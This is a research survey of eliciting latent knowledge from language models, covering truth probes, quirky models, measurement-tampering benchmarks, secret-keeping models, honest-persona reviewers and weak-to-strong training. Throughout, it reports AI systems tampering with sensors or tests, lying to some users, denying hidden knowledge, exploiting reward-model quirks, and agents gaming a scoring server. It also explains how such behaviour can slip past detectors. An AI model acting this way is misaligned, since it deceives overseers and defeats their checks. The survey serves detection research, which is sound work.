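Another reply is that negation consistency was always one constraint among several. Burns told Roger that the CCS paper had not claimed to find a uniquely good direction. In Burns's companion essay, CCS produces a short list of candidates, and further tests select from it. The theorems don't refute this plan, because they show that the loss allows any property, whereas the list would contain only properties that a real model represents prominently.

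The plan does depend on the list being short, and Farquhar and colleagues doubted that it would be. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding more consistency requirements would not exclude them. A very capable model could also simulate a believer that isn't human. If it considers how it might be wrong about something, it could represent an agent just like itself except on that one point, and almost no test question would distinguish the two.

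In a discussion of the paper, the team gave a probability of more than 95% that CCS is unlikely to help directly with alignment, and about 70% that the same is true of consistency-based methods in general. They had no solid evidence that the list is long, and their failed search for political beliefs shows that it is hard to find even one clear example. In a 2024 talk on the work, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, the speaker suggested looking for structural differences between how a model represents truth and how it represents other things. That would be a new kind of constraint, closer to the penalties on internal structure that ARC had asked for in its prize contest.

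### Truth relative to a context

Many of these arguments assume that a model classifies each statement as true or false regardless of context. Schouten and colleagues tested how the classification changes with the surrounding text. They gave four models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, a description of a picture without the picture itself, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a claim like "The children are wet". They varied the description by negating it or by replacing it with an unrelated sentence or random characters.

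Probe scores for the claim changed with the first sentence, as they should in this case, since nothing else in the prompt bears on whether the children are wet. But unrelated and scrambled sentences often changed the scores too, and relevant ones sometimes moved them in the wrong direction. The kinds of error depended on the layer, the model and the data.

Schouten and colleagues also shifted the model's activations for the first sentence along the probe's direction, toward true or false, and checked how the activations for the claim moved along the same direction. The results suggest that the model uses this direction, among others, when it draws inferences from the text. This is some evidence that the direction meets Levinstein and Herrmann's condition about use.

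If truth probes report what is true given the text so far, text written from a false point of view could mislead them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,916 answers from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight lie-detection probes taken from earlier work failed, particularly when they had to compare correct and incorrect answers given by the same character. This test is closer to the worry about simulated beliefs than the Alice experiments are. The result applies to lie detectors generally, and von Klinski and colleagues attribute the failures to training data in which truth is correlated with other properties.

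### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) provides an unusually clean example of such data, though its probes have correct labels. In the paper's game, a model's prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the true bit and rivals the opposite.

| User | Secret bit | Answer the game calls for |
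|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose somebody trains a truth probe on conversations with allies, in which the model is honest. The secret bit and the expected answer always match in these conversations, so the labels can't determine which one the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the expected answer must add up to 1.

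Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit in conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs, which means it ranked nearly every pair of conversations with different bits the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide or erase the truth.

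The probes don't always give the wrong reading. Two other models never learned to lie selectively and gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and for these the probes trained on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfect on new conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Checking a probe on honest behaviour therefore doesn't show how it will score when the model lies.

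Jayabahu states most of the result's limits. The better probe was trained on about twice as many examples. Since the prompt states the bit, the probe may just read a copy of it. In a variant where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe still recovered it, but only in deeper layers. No model in that variant lied reliably. Adding the better probe's direction to Gemma's activations changed at most 2 of 1,000 false answers into true ones, so the model may not use what the probe reads.

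The table has the same structure as the SmartVault, with allies corresponding to the situations people understand and rivals to the undetectable theft. Jayabahu could separate the two readings by labelling examples that involve rivals. The main difficulty for ELK is that nobody can label the equivalent examples in ARC's problem.

### Which objections defeat the method

CCS was attractive because it seemed to offer answers that researchers could trust without checking. Farquhar and colleagues undermined that hope by proving that a low loss is no evidence that a probe has found truth, and by showing in experiments that probes settle on other properties when those stand out more. A researcher working with film reviews soon notices that the probe is sorting them by the words "banana" and "shed", but nobody would notice a similar error on questions beyond human knowledge.

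Roger's and Emmons's findings do less damage, because a probe can be accurate even if many other directions would have worked equally well and PCA would have found one of them. Their findings do undermine the stronger claim that logical consistency leads to a single truth direction. Similarly, the dependence on context, along with Levinstein and Herrmann's argument about belief, counts against treating a probe as a measure of a model's settled beliefs. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested newer detectors on models trained to hold hidden beliefs and likewise concluded that the detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

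An unsupervised probe can fail even when the information is in the model's activations, so the objections don't show that it is missing. In Laurito and colleagues' tests, probes trained with labels found the right answer 81% to 94% of the time in the same activations where CCS went wrong. The unsolved problem is how to choose the right feature without labels. Cluster-Norm helps only when the wrong feature is a distraction shared by both texts in a pair.

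People could check every answer in these experiments, so the results don't settle the case ARC cared about most, in which overseers can't check the answers. Testing that case would require a model that demonstrably has knowledge its overseers lack.

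## Test models that know more than they say

An experiment on ELK needs a model that knows the answer to a question, an overseer who doesn't, and an experimenter who can tell whether the method got it right. These requirements conflict. Nobody can score the result if the question is beyond human knowledge, so experimenters have to use questions that someone can answer, and the overseer's ignorance is partly a pretence.

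Researchers usually pretend not to know some of the correct answers. They run the method without those answers and use them only for grading. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, relate this to sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the people whose labels the method may use, but less than the experts who check the result.

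The experimenter also has to show that the model contains the answer, usually by training a probe on the withheld answers. If even that probe fails, the information may not be there. The test also has to include questions the overseer would get wrong, since only those distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator.

### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI's ELK project began by building on CCS. According to its project page, the aim was to draw out a model's knowledge directly, because people often say false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always true. To compare methods, Mallen and colleagues then made models that give wrong answers on cue.

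"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" uses 12 sets of questions, each with a correct answer key and a wrong one. The wrong keys follow simple rules that resemble mistakes somebody might make, and they sometimes agree with the correct key. In the prompts, a character called Alice answers correctly and one called Bob follows the wrong rule.

| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this the sum of the two numbers? | Yes, if it is the true sum with the first digit raised by one |
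| Is this city the capital of its region? | Yes, if it is the region's largest city |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes, if its longitude is above zero |
| Did this author write this book? | Yes, if the author's first name is right |
| Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |

Mallen and colleagues then fine-tuned language models to give the correct answer when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and Bob's answer when "Bob" did. To change the models as little as possible, they used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones alone. They fine-tuned eight base models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models.

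The experiment trains a probe on prompts that mention Alice and tests it on prompts that mention Bob. The correct answer in Alice's prompts is also the answer the model is about to give, so the probe could learn to read either one. The two often differ in Bob's prompts.

Mallen and colleagues reported how much of the gap between a bad probe and a good one each method closed:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

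All three AUROCs measure agreement with the correct answers. The floor comes from a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts. The best method, a linear probe trained with labels on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

Next they made the test harder by training probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and testing them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates an overseer who can label only easy cases and whose model is untruthful on hard ones. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap on average. The same method recovered 92% on the sentiment of product reviews but only 40% on a set of science questions.

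The choice of layer mattered a great deal. Probes in the middle of the network tended to keep giving the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while those in later layers sometimes switched to the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer, judged on new examples of the kind it was trained on. This rule doesn't require correct answers for Bob's prompts.

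When trained only on Alice's easy questions, CCS recovered 54% of the gap on the harder test. Because CCS needs no labels, it could also train on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones, but then it recovered just 15%. Its main advantage was that its probes rarely switched to predicting the model's output.

These scores can distinguish a probe for the truth from some human simulators but not others. If Bob is the mistaken overseer, a probe that predicted the answers of the person named in the prompt would match the correct answers in training and Bob's answers in the test, so it would score near the floor. The better probes did not do this. But a competent person would give Alice's answers to most of these questions, so a probe that predicted a well-informed person's answers would score as well as a probe for the truth.

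The probe may also have found nothing more general than Alice's opinions. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's prompts, those probes did not simply follow the model's output either. Apparently the models represented both characters' answers in both kinds of prompt. That is encouraging for anyone trying to recover a correct answer that the model doesn't output, but it is also what one would expect if fine-tuning had only taught the model about two characters, one of whom answers correctly.

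The "hard" questions are a weak stand-in for questions beyond human ability. Hard sums have larger numbers, and hard questions about cities involve smaller populations, though population turned out not to predict how well the models did. Mallen and colleagues acknowledged that their models generally can't produce anything that people would struggle to check.

### Sensors that can all be fooled

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came closest to building the SmartVault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). They defined measurement tampering as an AI interfering with several measurements at once so that a task appears to have succeeded when it hasn't. For example, a coding model might alter the tests of its own code so that they pass.

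In the first of their four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program and the diamond is an object in the list. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code that can add objects, remove them or rewrite parts of the program. Three sensors then report the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness of any object in it, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

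| What the code does | Shine | Hardness | Description | Diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vault alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takes the diamond | No | No | No | No |
| Takes the diamond and leaves a hard rock | No | Yes | No | No |
| Also rewrites the shine and description functions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Roger and colleagues called the first row a real positive and the last a fake positive. They divided the programs into a trusted set and an untrusted set. The trusted programs use only 29 simple templates for the robber's and protector's actions, which never lead to successful tampering, so the sensors are reliable. The untrusted programs also draw on 76 harder templates. A detection method may use the sensor readings for these programs, but not information about whether the diamond is there. ARC had likewise separated situations that people understand from those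 they don't.

The training data had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, 10% of which were fake positives and 40% real positives. The predictor was a code model with 350 million parameters that learned to predict the readings from a program's text. The task was to turn it into a detector that gives real positives higher scores than fake ones.

This design distinguishes the two reporters. A human simulator that relies on the sensors treats real and fake positives alike, so its AUROC is 0.5. It could do better only if the predictor happened to be less confident about the readings when they were faked. A score well above 0.5 is therefore evidence that a method has detected something besides the readings.

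### How the tampering detectors worked

The most successful method used examples of failed tampering. If one sensor shows a diamond and another doesn't, people can tell that something has interfered with the sensors without knowing where the diamond is. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to separate programs with conflicting readings from trusted programs, hoping that the predictor would represent successful tampering much as it represents failed tampering. The probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on the diamond data.

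Another probe learned to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, whether real or fake. Fake positives should be less familiar than real ones, so the probe should be more confident that they were untrusted. It scored 0.91. A third method removed from the activations the direction that separates all-positive readings from the rest, then trained a probe on the trusted set. Without that information about the sensor readings, the probe would have to rely on something else, perhaps the diamond.

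The fourth method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrained the whole model to predict whether all three sensors would be positive, but left out untrusted programs where all three were. It still trained the model to predict each sensor separately on those programs. Roger and colleagues hoped that the model would then base its overall prediction on the diamond and ignore the tricks that can fool one sensor. The method scored 0.89, but it scored 0.90 without the training on separate sensors, so it probably doesn't work for this reason. Christiano helped devise both this method and the probe for failed tampering.

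Roger and colleagues were inconsistent about these scores, writing in one place that four methods come close to a probe trained with the correct answers and in another that none does. The methods worked about equally well on kinds of tampering that were absent from the training data.

Results on the other three datasets were weaker. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target that plans either to earn the money or to fool the auditor. The three measurements were GPT-4's guesses about what the auditor would find on the bank's website, in a phone call to the bank and in the transaction records. The probe for failed tampering did best but scored far below a probe trained on correct labels, which was almost perfect. Some simple methods did worse than chance, because what they had learned from the trusted stories was more common in the fake positives than in the real ones.

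In another dataset, the task was to judge whether a function in a computer program is correct, with its test results as the measurements. No method beat the simple baselines. In the last dataset, a deliberately convoluted task about edits to a piece of text, the probe for failed tampering had a modest lead. Roger and colleagues suspected that the datasets partly explained these results. A function that passes some of its tests and fails others is usually wrong, so conflicting test results are not a sign of tampering.

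Roger and colleagues also produced something very like a human simulator. In a variant of the stories, they stated whether the auditor's checks would conflict and whether the auditor would see evidence of tampering. The probe for failed tampering then stopped working. Their explanation was that the probe had learned whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether any tampering took place. They had made this feature unrealistically easy to find, but the result shows that their test can expose a human simulator. Training an entire model from scratch on the same labels worked much better, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 in some versions.

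It is less certain that the predictor for the diamond data knew where the diamond was. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and the common words in the programs with random letters, a new model predicted the readings almost as well as the original had. They took this as a hint that the models relied mostly on patterns in the data and little on their knowledge of code. The overseer's ignorance is also assumed, since a programmer could read most of these programs and see what happened to the diamond.

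Even a perfect tampering detector would solve only part of ELK. It would help with questions that sensors can answer when nobody interferes with them, such as whether a power plant is generating electricity. Roger and colleagues thought such questions covered many of the tasks people will give to AI and offered the best combination of importance and tractability within ELK. A detector wouldn't help people judge an AI's research if they can't break good research down into measurable results. The best method also needs examples of failure, and an AI that always tampers successfully would provide none.

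### Models that deny having a secret

In 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, took a different approach and trained models to use a fact while denying that they know it. They built three families:

- One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word itself appears nowhere in its training data.
- One follows an instruction hidden in the prompt in an encoded form, for example to answer in three sentences, and won't reveal what the instruction was.
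- One gives advice suited to a user of a particular gender, but says it has no information about the user's gender.

To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required those secrets. In the third family, for instance, the right choice between two answers depended on the user's gender. The models did about as well as ordinary versions that had the secret in their prompt, while ordinary versions without it did little better than chance.

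A smaller language model, told what kind of secret to look for, then acted as auditor and tried to guess the secret from one exchange, with or without an elicitation method. Some methods read the tested model's activations, for example by listing the words most strongly represented partway through the network. Others, called black-box methods, use only the text that goes into the model and comes out of it.

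The black-box methods were the most effective. When the auditor questioned the model directly, the best of them let it guess correctly more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Reading the activations also helped with both, but less. Almost no method worked on the secret word in this test, though combinations of methods did better.

Cywiński and colleagues offered the explanation that a language model can refuse a question without using the fact it is hiding, so the fact may be missing from its activations at that moment. Any probe would therefore have to look at the activations while the model is using its secret. The SmartVault's predictor differs because it has to represent the theft in order to forecast the footage.

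An outsider who reads only a refusal can't guess the user's gender better than chance, so a method that imitated the outsider would fail this test, as it should. But the test doesn't show which kind of reporter training would produce, because most of these methods don't train a reporter on human answers, and so nothing pushes them towards imitating people. The results show that a fact can be extracted when the auditor already knows that it exists and what it is about. Cywiński and colleagues added that a person might uncover the same secrets by talking to the models for longer.

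### A second personality that reviews the first

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) did train a reporter in *Split Personality Training*. It is a set of extra weights that stays off while a language model answers a user, so training it can't change how the original model behaves. After the answer, the researchers switch the weights on, and the altered model, which they call the honest persona, reviews the answer and ends its review with PASS or FAIL.

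Dietz and colleagues saw that such a reporter could turn into a human simulator. If the training reviews contain only what an outsider could work out from the answer, the easiest thing for the reporter to learn is to imitate the outsider. They therefore collected two answers to each task, one written under a neutral prompt and one under a prompt that encourages some fault, such as flattery. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reviews with access to both answers and both prompts. The full dataset contained 28,321 examples from several models and covered 11 kinds of misbehaviour.

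The main test used a replication, published by others, of a model that Anthropic researchers had designed for practising audits. For the replication, Llama 3.3 70B was trained to exploit a list of fictional quirks in its reward model and to deny doing so. A reward model scores a model's answers during training, and one of the quirks was that it supposedly gave higher scores to answers that mention a country's population in brackets, whether or not it is relevant. Because the quirks are made up, a reader who hasn't heard of them has little reason to find such an answer suspicious.

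| Reviewer | Exploiting answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the new weights | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Honest persona, trained without related topics | 96.3% | 95.6% |

The fourth row comes from training on the altered model's own answers, using only the seven topics that weren't close to reward exploitation. The skill therefore carried over to a kind of misbehaviour that the reporter hadn't practised on. But the reviews were very poor at catching made-up statistics unless the training included them, perhaps because a model that invents a figure doesn't always represent it as invented. The researchers trained each version once and reported the best of two to four wordings of the request for a review.

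Here the outsider is the ordinary Llama, and the honest persona flagged more than twice as many of the exploiting answers as the ordinary Llama did. The comparison isn't quite even, because the ordinary Llama wasn't trained to write reviews. But many of the honest persona's reviews named the fictional quirk that an answer had exploited. An outsider couldn't learn that by practicing reviews, so the knowledge must have come from the model.

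It is less clear that the reviews report why the model wrote a particular answer. The network behind the honest persona has learned the list of quirks, so it could be spotting them in the text, as anyone who knew the list could. Dietz and colleagues also tried keeping the new weights off while the network processed the answer, so that the reviewer would have exactly the activations that had produced it. Overall accuracy fell from 96% to between 85% and 87%, though the change might be expected to help a reviewer that reads the model's original thinking. This version also had fewer ways to learn what to look for in the answer, which may explain some of the drop.

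The researchers tried to measure how much their method relies on a model judging its own answers as an outsider would. They trained one copy of Google's Gemma 3 12B to review its own answers and another to review answers by Qwen3 14B, a model from a different developer. They then swapped the prompts, so that answers written under the neutral prompt appeared below the prompt that encourages a fault, and vice versa. The swap misleads a reviewer that relies on clues in the text. It also disrupts any trace of the reasoning that led to the answer, which only a model reviewing its own work could have used.

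Accuracy fell by 9.2 points for Gemma's own answers and by 4.5 for Qwen's. Dietz and colleagues attributed 4.5 points to clues in the text and the remaining 4.7 to the model's knowledge of its own reasoning. The figures are rough because the subtraction assumes that the clues are equally useful in both sets of answers. They still suggest that the reporter was partly a human simulator, which its designers had tried to prevent.

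### What is artificial about planted knowledge

Experimenters who plant a fact in a model can score the result because they already know the fact, so the fact must fit human concepts. The user's gender, Bob's rule about capital cities and the list of quirks can all be described briefly in English. The problem of ontology identification therefore hardly arises. The diamond data come a little closer to raising it, because the model learned to predict sensor readings and nobody told it what a diamond was, but the vault is still a list that a person can inspect.

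Planting can also leave traces that make the fact too easy to find. Cywiński and colleagues found this in an earlier draft of their own work, where they had trained two of the families almost entirely on material related to the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret whatever the conversation was about, so methods that read activations looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data to try to remove the bias. Mallen and colleagues also warned that fine-tuning had probably overwritten some of the models' original workings, and that Alice and Bob did not have to compete for space with the many other people a language model represents.

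These models had learned to produce certain outputs. Their training did not penalise activations that revealed the truth, and none of them had learned to hide anything from a probe. Roger and colleagues wrote the tampering into their data by hand, and no AI was trying to avoid detection. If a system were rewarded for tampering, and a detector were part of its training, it might learn ways of tampering that the detector misses.

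Quirky models also differ from ARC's worst case in where the errors occur. A name in the prompt marks when the model will be wrong, and the model has a separate, truthful way of answering that the probe can learn from. Mallen and colleagues pointed out that a model might instead always use a method that doesn't track the truth but happens to give correct answers wherever people can check. A probe trained on the checkable questions would have no truthful behaviour to learn from, which is the situation ARC described.

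Both teams proposed more natural tests. Mallen and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a model on ordinary human feedback that contains mistakes, without marking them in the prompt, and seeing whether a probe can detect when the model repeats them. The overseer would then be wrong for the reasons people usually are, and a human simulator would repeat the mistakes too. Roger and colleagues wanted to train an AI that has an incentive to tamper, and to measure whether their detectors could be used to train it to do the task honestly.

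## Training strong models with weak labels or none

In December 2023 a team at OpenAI ran a large experiment on training with mistaken feedback, much as Mallen and colleagues suggested, but with a weaker AI model making the mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small language model label data and then trained a much larger one on those labels. The labels contained errors throughout, unlike the careful labels on easy cases that ARC had assumed. The small model stood in for human overseers and the large one for a superhuman AI. The team, which included Burns, who had devised CCS before he came to OpenAI, presented the set-up as a general way to study problems like ELK by experiment.

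### A small model as the supervisor

The experiment uses three models for each task. The supervisor is a small model that is trained on correct labels and then labels new examples. The student is a large model trained on the supervisor's labels. A second copy of the large model is trained on correct labels to show how well the student could have done. Success is measured by performance gap recovered, which works like the measure for quirky models, with the supervisor's accuracy as the floor and the second copy's as the ceiling.

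If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the second copy 80%, the student recovers half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that differed by up to seven orders of magnitude in training compute.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
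| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% with some closer in size to the student | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 10% | First training the student on the replies without the ratings |

Students almost always did better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues favoured the explanation that the large model already represents the task well, so the labels only have to indicate which task it is. But the results were weakest on the preference task, the one closest to how developers train chatbots. They concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

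The largest improvement came from the confidence term. It replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

For the largest students, α rose to 0.75 during training. Suppose the supervisor labels a statement 0 (false) and the student gives it a probability of 0.8. The student's answer rounds to 1, so the target is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, and training hardly pushes the student towards the supervisor's error. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the term raised the median gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. Like CCS, the method requires knowing roughly how many answers are true, because the rounding threshold was set so that half of each batch counted as true.

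### When the supervisor's errors are easy to copy

In principle, a student with unlimited data should learn to reproduce its supervisor's labels perfectly, errors included. There were signs of this on the preference task, where the accuracy of students much stronger than their supervisors often rose at first and then fell before they had seen all the data once. Yet larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them.

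Burns and colleagues warned that this might not hold for human supervisors. Their student models had no reason to be good at predicting a small model's mistakes, but a model trained on human text will be good at predicting what people think. They cited ARC's human simulator as the danger and tested an extreme version of it by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt, in a remark such as "I think this is correct", which made the supervisor trivial to copy. The average fraction of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

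This is the paper's most informative result for ELK. It suggests that the students' success depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to predict, whereas ARC's problem is about errors that a capable model can predict easily. The test is crude, since reading an answer from the prompt is much easier than working out what a person would believe, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. Its supervisor was a probe that used only some of the activations available to the student's probe, so the student could imitate it exactly. The student barely improved on this supervisor, but it did much better than its labels when the same number of errors were distributed at random.

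The language datasets may also have been too easy, because the student had probably read similar questions with correct answers during its original training. To avoid this, the team ran an experiment on images with a student that had learned only from unlabelled pictures. The supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the student still recovered about 42% of the gap.

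An appendix more directly tested ARC's hope that models trained on easy problems would also do well on hard ones. The team trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language datasets, large models trained on the easy part often did well.

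*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, also identified the supervisor's quality as a main limit and advised against training too long on the supervisor's labels.

### Later work at Anthropic

Burns and co-author Jan Leike later moved to Anthropic, which also worked on the weak-to-strong problem. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving four existing methods on small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% for about $18,000.

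The agents could submit their ideas to a server that scored them by the gap recovered, which can't be calculated without correct answers. They were therefore searching for methods that did well on a known answer key, which nobody has in ARC's problem. Anthropic reported that the agents also exploited the scoring in ways the company had not anticipated, and said the main difficulty in alignment research was shifting from having ideas to designing good tests. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the result in production.

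### Labels that predict one another

Burns and Leike also contributed to a method that does without a supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label a set of questions itself and then trained the model on those labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

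To calculate mutual predictability, one hides a single label, shows the model all the others, and takes the logarithm of the probability it gives the hidden label. One repeats this for every label and adds up the results. For 100 labels, the total is about −11 if the model gives each hidden label a probability of 0.9, and about −51 if it gives each 0.6. The total is high when the labels all follow one rule that the model recognises.

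Marking everything "True" would also make the labels easy to predict. Counting contradictions prevents this, because two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick an example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
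3. If this creates contradictions, switch to the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only some of the time, and less often as the search goes on.

The method repeats steps 2 to 4 and can return to an earlier example to correct it. It accepts a fall of 5 points with a probability of about 61% in the first step of the search and about 2% after a thousand steps. Accepting these falls early helps the search escape a bad start.

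The table compares Llama 3 models trained on ICM's labels with the same models trained on labels from the dataset, and with CCS probes.

| Task | Dataset's labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
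| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | Not tested |

The blog posts provide the clearest evidence that ICM does not simply reproduce human judgement. Wen and colleagues hired five people to guess the bloggers' gender, and they were right only about 60% of the time, so a model that imitated them would have scored about the same. The case was favourable, though, because nothing in the training rewarded agreement with people, and a model can learn how men and women write from text whose authors' gender is known.

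Wen and colleagues also used a faster version of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons between chatbot replies, and trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet on the resulting preferences. On average it scored as well as a version trained on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another Anthropic reward model graded the replies, so the scores don't show whether the replies were true.

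ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing. They hoped that mutual predictability would exclude the irrelevant properties that Farquhar and colleagues had proved CCS can select. It does exclude patterns that the model can't recognise, but a widespread false belief is a pattern that a language model recognises easily. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes ICM, debate and similar methods as searching for the answers that are jointly most likely under the pretrained model. Answers can be jointly likely because they are true or because the same people tend to believe them all.

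### Cheaper methods with similar scores

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including ICM co-author Fabien Roger, investigated why ICM works. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* found that much simpler methods came close to ICM on some of the same tasks. When choosing the more helpful reply, a model shown one example with a random label scored within a point of a model shown several correctly labelled ones. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the model what kind of answer to give.

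On the maths problems, the model scored about 61% with random labels, compared with 68% with correct ones. Bootstrapping, in which the model's answers to some questions become the examples in the prompt for the next round, closed much of that gap. Training a model on its own first answers, with contradictions removed, also worked nearly as well as training on correct labels for both tasks.

Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code, although they confirmed the settings with ICM's authors. On the task about helpful replies, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search finished. They also found a likely leak in the misconceptions test. Its consistency check used the correct answers to decide which responses had to share a label, so recognising one obviously false response could settle the labels of several others. This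 weakens the result in the table that seemed most relevant to ELK, where the model rejected claims that many people believe.

They saw no strong reason to expect the simple methods to elicit superhuman knowledge from a very capable model, because the methods might fail where people share a consistent and prominent false belief. The methods would then produce a human simulator even without human labels.

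### Three stress tests

Many of the same researchers then built datasets meant to make such methods fail. Canavan and colleagues argued that earlier tests had been too favourable because truth was the most prominent feature, about half the answers were true, and every question had a definite answer. They tested Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters.

| Method | Correct labels it trains on | How it judges a statement |
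|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | None | Asks the model directly |
| Bootstrapped prompting | None | Shows the model its own earlier answers as examples |
| CCS and PCA probes | None | Reads the activations for contrast pairs |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Easy comparisons of numbers | Applies the trained probe to the harder task |
| Hybrid probe | The same easy comparisons | Combines CCS training on hard questions with labels on easy ones |
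| Ensembles | None, or the easy comparisons | Adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes |

They also trained probes and wrote prompts with correct labels for the hard task, to show what was possible. The comparison somewhat favored the label-free probes, because they used the correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true".

The first test used pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggested that the professor's opinion had a larger effect because it was a more prominent feature for the model.

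They found the same problem without adding anything to the text. They took statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, chosen so that a statement's accuracy was unrelated to whether it leaned left or right. Every method mostly tracked political leaning when the prompt asked about it. When the prompt asked instead whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with political leaning than with accuracy. In a similar test on comments from news sites, even when the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods tracked how toxic it was about as well or better.

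This is strong evidence against trusting these methods on questions nobody can check. The professor example has the same weakness as the earlier tests with Alice's stated opinion, because the methods may only have detected which solution matched the number in the prompt.

People looking for rare misbehaviour by an AI will have mostly harmless examples to train on. This should be a problem for CCS, because subtracting the averages removes much of the information about truth when nearly all the answers are the same.

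On the maths problems, CCS and PCA probes did much worse than on balanced data when all the training solutions were correct, as expected. When all the solutions were wrong, they did as well or better. Canavan and colleagues called this surprising and did not explain it. Imbalance is therefore a risk, but the argument about averages isn't enough to predict when it will do harm.

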